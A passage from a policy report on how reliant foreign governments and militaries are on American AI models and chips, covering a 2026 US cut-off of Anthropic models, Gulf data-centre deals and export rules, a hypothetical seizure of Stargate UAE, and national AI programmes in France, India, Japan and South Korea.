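It may also understate how easily Washington could withdraw access again. The June order hit American customers as hard as foreign ones, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can separate foreigners from Americans next time, a cut-off will barely affect American users, and a government could maintain it for much longer.

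### Foreign revenue as a restraint

Some people expect American AI companies' foreign revenue to protect customers abroad from losing access. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron told the G7 nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be cut off at any moment, so Washington had its own reasons to share it. CEPA, a think tank, makes a similar case after the event, writing that European and Asian customers have begun to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese open-weight models.

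In June, Anthropic had to withdraw access despite strong commercial reasons to continue. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told the government that the order was a mistake, but neither its objection nor its commercial interests delayed the cut-off. Revenue gives the company a reason to resist, but the decision belongs to officials who aren't responsible for that revenue.

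Revenue may have had more influence on how long the controls lasted. Three days into the suspension, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides seemed to want a quick settlement. The government's reason, in Rozenshtein's view, was that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The restoration of access eighteen days after the letter fits that view, but the new safeguard could explain it equally well.

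The restraint is probably weakest in a war. Customers who lose trust take months or years to move elsewhere, so most of the supplier's losses come later. A government that wants to stop an ally's offensive this week might accept those losses, much as it accepts the cost of sanctions. A small client also has less bargaining power than the EU, because its whole national market may be worth less to the supplier than one large American bank.

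Some companies have tried to reassure customers by promising to resist orders to suspend service. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft pledged in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Such a pledge is useful in a long dispute, but it would help less against an order with a 90-minute deadline, unless a judge suspended the order almost immediately or the company defied it.

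### Access since June

The government has also influenced access to new models without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It said it had told the government who the partners were. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers to show officials a model for up to 30 days before releasing it.

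Delaying a release attracts less protest than withdrawing access, because no working system stops. The effect of delays on a client builds up with each generation of models. If foreign users get every new model two months late, they keep their access but always face opponents and partners with something better.

Companies can also withhold access on their own initiative. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and reportedly declined to give it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, although similar American bodies had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times, which also reported that British officials were worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The gap had ended by December, when the institute reported that it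 had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

The voluntary accord AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September doesn't appear to change the position of foreign users. The commitments Reuters described in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. They wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter or require a company to keep serving an ally.

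### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier can also restrict a foreign military's access without an order from its own government. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was keeping recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, with some of the recordings stored in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services the unit used, because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

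Microsoft relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that the ministry was using AI services. The company said that it had not read the unit's files.

The withdrawal seems to have done limited damage to the unit. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Stored recordings are easy to move if the owner has warning and another company will take them. A closed model is much harder to replace, because the customer can't take it along and has to adapt its software to a competitor's model.

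### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's other dispute in 2026 was with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of defence work. Chatham House notes that no other American company had been given that label before. Anthropic sued, and the case was still going on in July.

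On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, but the break was not complete. That same day, Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) summarised a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, to help it use Mythos for intelligence. It was unclear whether the agency was using the model in offensive operations.

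Some commentators saw the export order as a continuation of this dispute. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged that view by writing on X that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection. If there was one, foreign users lost access to their models partly because of a dispute over American military contracts, and they could not have prevented the loss by behaving well.

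### Whether a producer state is a client of its own firms

The American armed forces buy frontier models from a few companies rather than training their own. Any of these companies can refuse a contract, insist on conditions or train its model to decline certain tasks, and in February one of them said no. As a customer, the United States therefore shares some of the problems that the British and the Emiratis face.

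But Washington has options that a foreign government lacks. It can turn to OpenAI or Google, which are subject to the same laws, and it can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes from the Fable 5 ban that the government, not the companies, will decide which models and uses are too dangerous. The June order supports that conclusion for decisions to stop a service.

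It is harder to force a company to provide a useful military system than to withdraw a model. Anthropic could comply with the export order by disabling two models, but a military system needs people who keep adapting it, such as the engineers at the National Security Agency. A company forced to cooperate could do the work slowly or badly, and its best staff might leave. The government could perhaps seize the weights and run them with its own people, but like any client holding a stored model, it would then have trouble renewing it, at least until another American company produced a better one.

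This dependence doesn't make the United States a client state in the sense used here, because the consent it sometimes needs is that of a company subject to US law, not of another state. A foreign force using the same models needs the consent of both the company and Washington. Unit 8200 lost services because its supplier objected, and Glasswing's foreign members lost theirs because the US government objected.

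## Gulf data centres built on American chips

Unit 8200 and the Glasswing members relied on services that their suppliers ran on machines elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres on their own soil, but a state that hosts chips commands them only if it can decide what work they do even when the supplier objects. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that mixing suppliers has given Gulf governments more options but hasn't made them technologically independent.

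### Who owns and runs the Emirati campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership and a campus with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the computing power for approved cloud providers and large American cloud companies, and promised stricter checks on customers.

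A week later, G42 and its partners announced the first large project on the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) states that G42 will build it and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) concludes that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, G42 would pay for the chips as well as the building and rent both to tenants, who would decide what runs on the chips.

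The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42. That gives the government a great deal of influence over the buildings and the budget, but not over the operators' passwords or OpenAI's models. Emirati government agencies and commercial institutions would use the models as customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every one of them to the world's most advanced models.

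The partnership reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, but progress was slower than that. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first permits did not cover G42, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only data centres run by approved American operators would qualify.

G42 got its own approval in late 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements, according to Salaam Gateway's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE, Saudi*. If a GB300 matches about 2.5 H100s in performance, as the GB200 does, the approved chips were equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. That is 1.75 times the three-year allocation the diffusion rule would have given the whole country, but only about a third of what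 Epoch AI expects in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### Security terms and the July 2026 rule

G42 had to give up most of its Chinese connections. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, it received a board seat, and G42 agreed to end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. The UAE also promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 keeps its licensed chips under a set of controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which AI Spectrum India describes as approved under US guidelines.

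In July 2026 Washington relaxed its side of the arrangement. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that lets three kinds of buyer import AI chips into the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, explicitly including the defence ministry and the armed forces
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle
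- G42 and its cloud company, Core42

*US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* (Eastland and King) reports that the rule sets no cap on quantities, so the reported 20 per cent share for G42 may no longer matter much. Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, still needs a licence or separate approval.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. Under the rule, both are expected to have become American companies by then. If they haven't, they must apply again for permission to buy chips freely. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026) reports that G42, the UAE's main AI company, plans to make the change. Neither the change nor a renewed approval would make the UAE more independent, though becoming American might give G42 a more reliable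 supply.

The permission for the armed forces is more useful. A defence ministry that buys its own chips, keeps them in its own building and runs models whose weights it holds would have control over that computing power that it doesn't have over Stargate UAE. No such purchase is publicly documented. BIS put the rule into effect on the day it announced it, without asking for comments first, and could presumably withdraw it as quickly. The UAE would still have any chips delivered before the withdrawal.

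American critics think the UAE got too good a deal. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States received in return. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it received Emirati support in the war against Iran and a renewed promise to match investment at home with investment in American data centres. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that China could obtain the chips through the UAE or rent them remotely.

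### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and makes separate deals with American suppliers, including Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google Cloud. In late 2025 it was approved for the same number of chips as G42, with the same kind of requirements. The July rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain still needs licences.

The Saudis have conceded less on China. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that Huawei still has a role in the kingdom's 5G network and that Washington has not made the Saudis break with Chinese technology, as G42 had to. The Saudi government therefore keeps a possible second supplier. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so this option is probably worth more in negotiations than it would be after an American cut-off.

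Humain seems to have more control over its machines than the UAE has over Stargate, because it is the buyer and there is no similar public commitment to hand the whole site to American operators. But if Humain contracts to rent most of its capacity to American companies, those companies will control the models and much of the software, as they do in Abu Dhabi.

### What is actually running

Announcements of Gulf projects usually give the power of the finished site in gigawatts, which says little about how many chips are working today.

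| Stage, late 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | More than 6 GW planned by Humain |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in 2025; no cap for approved buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
| Delivered | More than 21,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft by November 2025; a first batch under the 2025 partnership by May 2026 | A first shipment to Humain in December 2025 |
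| Running | Microsoft's chips; nothing yet at Stargate UAE, by Epoch AI's estimate | Not reliably established |

Microsoft brought its chips into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying it uses them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. The clearest example of working AI capacity in the UAE is entirely under an American company's control.

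The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced the May 2026 shipment. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) covers the Saudi delivery. Neither shipment's size appears to be public, so it's unclear how much of either licence the companies have used.

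In its 23 November update, Epoch AI estimated that none of Stargate UAE was running but that the first 200 megawatts would start in December. It expects this phase to have the computing power of 253,000 H100 chips and the full gigawatt to be ready around January 2028. The estimate is less certain than it looks because the latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran began.

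الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain considers its plan for more than six gigawatts on schedule but is still trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres. A newswire commentary, IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), treats 467 megawatts as the figure that matters for Saudi Arabia. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish how much of the power goes to Humain's AI chips.

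### Models made in the Gulf

The Gulf states would need fewer foreign models if they had good ones of their own. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. The largest early version has 180 billion parameters, which take up 180 gigabytes at one byte each, so it can run on a single server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The institute relied on Amazon's cloud to train that version, but the UAE can keep using it without anyone's permission.

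The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning, with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras. The university built it on Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds no evident contractual barrier to using Qwen this way, despite the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China. Using published weights doesn't require a relationship with the developer that Washington could ask the UAE to end.

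Neither model is at the frontier. Their main military value is probably the practice they have given Emirati engineers in training, adapting and running models, which would be useful if the foreign engineers left. The UAE's research centres, and the stake that an Abu Dhabi fund called MGX holds in the French developer Mistral, suggest that the country is hedging a little, although the ambassador has said that it is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging.

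### Military use

The public evidence doesn't show Emirati or Saudi forces using these data centres for operations. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes work on military AI by EDGE, the UAE's state-owned arms group, and the American company L3Harris, but doesn't connect it to the large clusters. The UAE, at least, appears to expect some military use. Its armed forces are on the list of approved chip buyers, and officials planning the campus have discussed special protection for facilities that hold military data.

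CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that countries could use chips meant for civilians to jump-start military programmes. This is easy if the state runs the chips and needs only to load a different model, but if OpenAI and Oracle run them, the armed forces have to ask the companies or take over the data centre.

### If the host seized a data centre

Suppose that in 2027 the first phase of Stargate UAE is running with about 100,000 GB300s, and the UAE wants to fight a war that Washington opposes. The US government orders American companies to stop serving the UAE, and Emirati troops occupy the site. Nothing suggests that the UAE plans this. The exact protections for the site aren't public, so what follows assumes a competent operator.

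On the first day of a seizure, the state has the buildings, the electricity and all the chips, which its own company probably owned already. It almost certainly has no working copy of OpenAI's models. A careful operator encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key in a separate system, perhaps in another country. The servers fetch the key when they start the model and hold readable weights in memory while it runs. If the operator sees soldiers at the gate, it can withdraw the key, erase the files and shut down the servers in minutes.

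The troops might try to prevent this by cutting the data cables before entering. Some servers could then still have weights in memory, but these would be lost when the power went off, and confidential computing would keep them encrypted there even while the chips were working. The state's best chance of getting the weights would be an insider who had copied them or the key beforehand. The state couldn't use encrypted weights without the key, though it might keep the disks in case it obtained the key later.

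After a month, the state could have part of the cluster running again with other models. G42's staff know the power and cooling systems, and Core42 already runs clouds. They would have to reset the machines, install their own software and get the network between the chips working. If the operator had set the servers to start only software it had signed, this could take much longer or fail on many machines.

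Even a tenth of the cluster, or 10,000 chips, could run about 2,500 copies of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each copy takes about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so four GB300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it and have memory left for processing requests. That would be plenty for translating intercepts or sorting satellite images, though the model would be weaker than the one the state had used the month before.

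If the state lost 10 to 20 per cent of its chips each year and could not replace them, it would have 64,000 to 81,000 left after two years. It could still install newer open-weight models. Its opponents would have newer chips and models, and the state would have lost its place in the queue for both.

| | First day | After a month | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 100,000, mostly locked or idle | Perhaps a tenth or more in use | 64,000 to 81,000 not yet failed, if staff can run them |
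| Supplier's closed models | None, unless an insider helps | None | None, and any stolen copy is out of date |
| Falcon, K2 Think and other open weights | Stored copies, but few machines ready | Running on the restored machines | Running, with newer published versions |
| Outside support | Ends | None | None, unless the dispute ends |

The seizure would give the UAE a large amount of ageing hardware, but it would interrupt the country's AI services at the start of the war and risk everything else it gets from the United States. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A government that expected such a crisis would do better to use the July rule now, buying a few thousand chips for its own armed forces and storing model weights for them. That would give it less computing power than the seizure, but it would not lose a month or have to attack its supplier's staff.

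### The hosts' bargaining power

Gulf governments have more influence over their suppliers than most clients do. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, and Gulf funds were the largest contributors. The American government values total Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

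The Gulf also has energy that AI companies want. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, and few countries could offer that much to one project. Chipmakers also depend on the region, because Qatar supplies over a third of the world's helium, which they need to make chips, and much of the gas that generates Taiwan's electricity.

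This influence helped the UAE go, within fourteen months, from negotiating for each batch of chips to buying them without a licence or a cap, although its help in the war probably mattered as much as its money. CSIS expects computing power to give the Gulf more weight in American AI policy, much as oil once put it at the centre of American foreign policy. CSET worries that the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned", which would be a problem for Washington only if the hosts had some freedom of action.

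The supplier's sunk investment offers less protection than it first appears to. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's first phase at $7.6 billion and of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. If G42 owns the chips, much of that money is Emirati. In a cut-off, OpenAI would lose a data centre it had planned to use, but G42 would be left with idle machines and the bill for them. Microsoft has more of its own money at risk because it plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE.

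Competition between the hosts also weakens their bargaining position. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building similar facilities separately instead of bargaining together, as they sometimes do over oil. An American company unhappy with one country can therefore deal with the other instead.

All of this makes a cut-off less likely but no less effective. The US government might hesitate for months before offending one of its largest foreign investors, but if it did order a cut-off, owning shares in OpenAI would not let that investor keep a model running in Abu Dhabi.

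### Iranian attacks on data centres

The first serious interruption to cloud computing in the Gulf was caused by enemy attacks rather than a supplier's decision. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, the attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region had still not returned to normal in September, so the disruption had already lasted far longer than the June cut-off of Anthropic's models.

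Iran said that it had targeted cloud facilities because of their role in supporting military operations. The US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during the strikes on Iran, but there is no public evidence that this work ran in the Gulf. Iran's claim still shows a risk of hosting machines for others. An enemy may bomb data centres in the UAE because of what American companies run there, even though the UAE can't direct what they run.

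In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with extra protection, but the UAE would probably spread the rest of the five gigawatts across the country instead of building it all on one campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

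Air defences helped a good deal in this war, intercepting thousands of missiles and drones over the UAE. Spare capacity also helps. The 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant briefly stopped nearly half of Saudi oil production, but the Saudis restored full output within weeks because they had spare equipment and could replace parts quickly. A data centre is harder to restore because its most important replacement parts come from Nvidia, and getting them depends on the US government's continued goodwill.

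Dispersal would make the computing power harder to destroy in one attack. It could also give the UAE control of more of that power if its armed forces bought and ran the machines in the mountain sites. If American companies ran those sites too, the UAE would be better protected from Iran but just as exposed to a decision by the US government.

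## National programmes in France, India, Japan and other states

The Gulf states have built most of their AI capacity by hosting American companies. France, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain have smaller sites, but their own people run more of the machines, and several of them train their own models. That could make them more independent than the Gulf states in a war, even with far fewer chips.

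### What the CNAS index counts

The CNAS index, the broadest public survey of these programmes, covered 184 projects in June 2026. CNAS classes 59 per cent of them as infrastructure, 32 per cent as models and 9 per cent as data. Infrastructure is growing fastest and made up 80 per cent of the projects governments launched in the first half of 2026. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of all disclosed spending, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Many of the other countries are only starting, and 40 per cent of the countries in the index back a single project.

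More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. American companies, especially Nvidia, therefore take part in about half of all the projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August editions of the index, and is about half among projects added since January 2026.

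Some of this apparent move towards independence may only reflect missing information. The entry for 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputing project in north-western Spain, lists only Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify which chips the project will use. They will very probably come from Nvidia or AMD, another American chip designer. Under its published method, CNAS counts a chip supplier as a partner even without a formal partnership, so confirming either supplier would move the project to the other column. New projects are more likely to have gaps like this because many haven't bought their hardware yet.

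The spending totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. Project counts give every project the same weight, so a $4.2 million computing grant for the University of Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud.

CNAS gives India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan as examples of places that each have working programmes for computing, models and data. France isn't among them, perhaps because the CNAS index covers government-backed projects and Mistral, the main French developer, is a private company. Who paid for a model matters little for military purposes, provided the armed forces can keep running it.

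### France

The strongest AI model from outside the United States and China is French, and France's armed forces have a contract to run its developer's models on their own machines.

Most of the computing power is at Mistral's data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first deployment, of 18,000 GB200 systems, is already running, and that Mistral plans 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the lenders, describes an $830 million loan for 13,800 of the newer GB300 chips at the same site, due to start work in the second quarter of 2026. It isn't clear whether the two figures overlap. If NVIDIA's "systems" are single chips, 18,000 of them have about the same processing performance as 45,000 H100s, and the American cluster Colossus 2, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at about 550,000 chips, has about thirty times as many chips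 as Mistral's first deployment.

France's public research supercomputers also depend on American chips. According to CEA, the French atomic energy commission, the next large one, Alice Recoque, will use AMD chips alongside a European-designed processor from SiPearl. CSET notes that French start-ups such as VSORA are designing AI chips. Their designs alone wouldn't end the dependence, because France has no factory that could make a leading AI chip.

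Mistral launched its best model, Large 4, as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres with 3,800 Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports about five times as many chips in Mistral's first deployment, so Mistral could probably train a successor with the chips it already has.

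Mistral's Large 4 is still far behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave the preview 38 points on an index that combines many tests. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this was the best score for a model from outside the United States and China, but lower than those of open models from four Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis' later listing, *Mistral*, gives the preview 25 points and the strongest setting of the released version 26. The company seems to have changed the scale since the first score, so the 38 can't be compared with current scores. According to LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), Large 4 can't rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

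Downing found Large 4's best result in cybersecurity. Mistral says the model leads other open-weight models in coding and defensive security, though a developer's choice of comparisons usually favours its own product. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is also pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

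LeMagIT considers the cost of running Large 4 its biggest weakness. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Large 4 took about 15 minutes per task at its medium setting, compared with less than 5 for Mistral's older Medium 3.5. A slower model needs more chips to do the same work in the same time, which matters to a military that can't buy more.

France's armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, which covers all the armed services, the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the ministry can run the software on its own premises and hasn't disclosed the contract's value. Marchandon's *France’s armed forces ministry awards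 Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) quotes a statement that the products will run on France's own infrastructure.

According to *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), the partnership's uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic army unit called Pendragon. The last two are much closer to combat than anything most national programmes have disclosed. Mistral (2026) says it is also working with AMIAD on robotics and on models built into other equipment.

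The ministry also has a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, in a fort at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. The Ministère des Armées (2024) ordered it from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange, and OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) dates its launch to September 2025. Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearance maintain it. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense*, it trains models on sensitive recordings, for example to recognise targets in radar images or classify enemy transmitters. The ministry's announcement didn't name the chipmaker, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise builds most of its AI machines around Nvidia or AMD chips, so Asgard's chips are almost certainly American.

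France therefore passes the permission test for anything that it runs on Asgard or a similar machine. A French company made the model, the ministry can store the weights, and no American operator needs to log in. France also does well on secrecy, although orders for spare parts would give a supplier some idea of how heavily the ministry was using the hardware. Endurance would probably be several years, judging by the failure rates of large clusters. France is weak on renewal because it can train a better model without American help but can't replace the chips. Unlike France's own nuclear missiles, its military AI therefore depends on the United States, roughly as Trident does.

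The ministry seems aware of this. When it ordered Asgard, it announced an industrial plan for future military supercomputers that involves the arms procurement agency, the nuclear weapons designers and the foreign intelligence service. Money may limit the plan. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du directeur de l'Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (2025), the government planned to spend a little over €2 billion on all defence AI by 2030, which is less than Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of the cost of a single cluster of 100,000 chips.

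### India

India has eleven projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The largest is the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to Singh and Sengupta. The mission subsidises chips that Indian researchers and start-ups rent from approved companies. By late 2025, about 38,000 chips were available this way, according to the government. They are of different types and spread across many companies and locations, so India couldn't easily use them all to train one model.

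Most of these chips are American, and CSET finds that India also relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of its cloud computing. A chip in an Indian company's data centre is safer from a cut-off than one in an American company's data centre in Mumbai, because the Indian government could order the Indian company to keep it running. Woodward and Rogoyski also list a supercomputer that the UAE is financing in India. If that supercomputer needs American export licences, India will depend on the United States through the UAE, which is itself an American client.

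Sarvam AI is the best-known Indian developer. In April 2025 the government chose it to build a national model and gave it subsidised use of 4,096 H100s. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch for Indian languages. The larger has 105 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Large 4. CNAS gives no test scores for them, but it judges that all the models in its index that countries trained from scratch are far behind the frontier.

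Such a model can still be good enough for some sensitive work. CNAS gives the example of Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than one from the American company Meta. India's armed forces could similarly benefit from a model that was good at Punjabi, Urdu or Bengali, which they could run without sending intercepted messages abroad.

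India set up a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019. After the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, a senior army officer said the army had used its own AI software to combine sensor data and identify threats. That was specialised software rather than a general-purpose model. It is unclear how much the armed forces use models from the Indian company Sarvam or the IndiaAI Mission's chips.

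India would pass the permission test on Indian-run machines and could probably keep its AI working for years. Singh and Sengupta find India weaker in models than in data or computing, and warn that it has no coordinated way to update its models, correct them and check their behaviour after release. This could shorten endurance, since an unmaintained model becomes less useful even if the chips still work. India fails on renewal because its first large chip factory, under construction in Gujarat, will make much older types of chip than AI needs.

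### Japan

Chatham House describes Japan's motives as mainly economic. The working population is shrinking quickly, and the government hopes AI will make up for some of the missing workers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as selective fallback, in which the country keeps some capacity of its own but still relies on global suppliers for the rest.

That fallback includes ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer near Tokyo with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which opened to researchers and companies in January 2025. If it ran at 40 per cent of its maximum 16-bit speed with no other users, it would need about sixteen months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold the diffusion rule used for closed models. It is much better suited to running models or training medium-sized ones.

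In one respect, Japan has become more dependent on American chips as AI has grown more important. Its flagship scientific supercomputer, Fugaku, entered full operation in 2021 with processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Fujitsu will also supply the main processors for Fugaku's successor, but Nvidia will help design the part that does most of the AI work.

Since 2024 Japan's economy ministry has paid for computing time for the country's model developers through a scheme called GENIAC. The scheme has helped to produce several models of around 100 billion parameters, including one from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. Most are intended to be good at Japanese rather than to compete with the best American models. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about a trillion yen (around $6.5 billion) over five years on a much larger model,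 aiming for one trillion parameters. Mistral reached that size in 2026, by which time the largest open Chinese model had 2.8 trillion.

Japan's military use of AI is mostly at an early stage, as far as is publicly known. In July 2024 the defence ministry listed seven areas in which it wanted to use AI, including target detection, intelligence analysis, command and uncrewed vehicles. The ABCI supercomputer is for civilian research, and moving civilian work into the armed forces may be harder than in France because the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's academics, has opposed military research since 1950.

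Japan's most ambitious project is the chipmaker Rapidus. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and the government has since committed well over a trillion yen to it. Rapidus made its first test transistors at a factory in Hokkaido in July 2025 and plans to begin mass production in 2027, using a two-nanometre process that is among the most advanced in the world. Preferred Networks, which designs AI chips, has agreed to work with Rapidus on making them. If this succeeds, Japan could design, manufacture and use an AI chip at home.

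Even with Rapidus's factory, Japan would still not be independent in renewal. Rapidus developed its process with the American company IBM, and it needs lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. The memory in AI chips comes mainly from South Korea. Washington could also use the authority it claims over foreign-made advanced chips to restrict what Rapidus makes. The factory would help Japan a great deal if China blockaded Taiwan and cut off its chip exports, but much less in a dispute with Washington.

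### South Korea

In June 2025 South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI. Chatham House reports that the country's lead AI strategist wants control of the whole system, so that no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The science ministry runs a competition in which several groups of companies build models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its entry contained a component taken from a Chinese open-weight model.

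SK Telecom's consortium built A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, for the competition and published the weights. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token. According to CNAS, the developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens.

A common rule of thumb gives the computing power needed for training as six operations for each active parameter and each token. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For A.X K1 this gives

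6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

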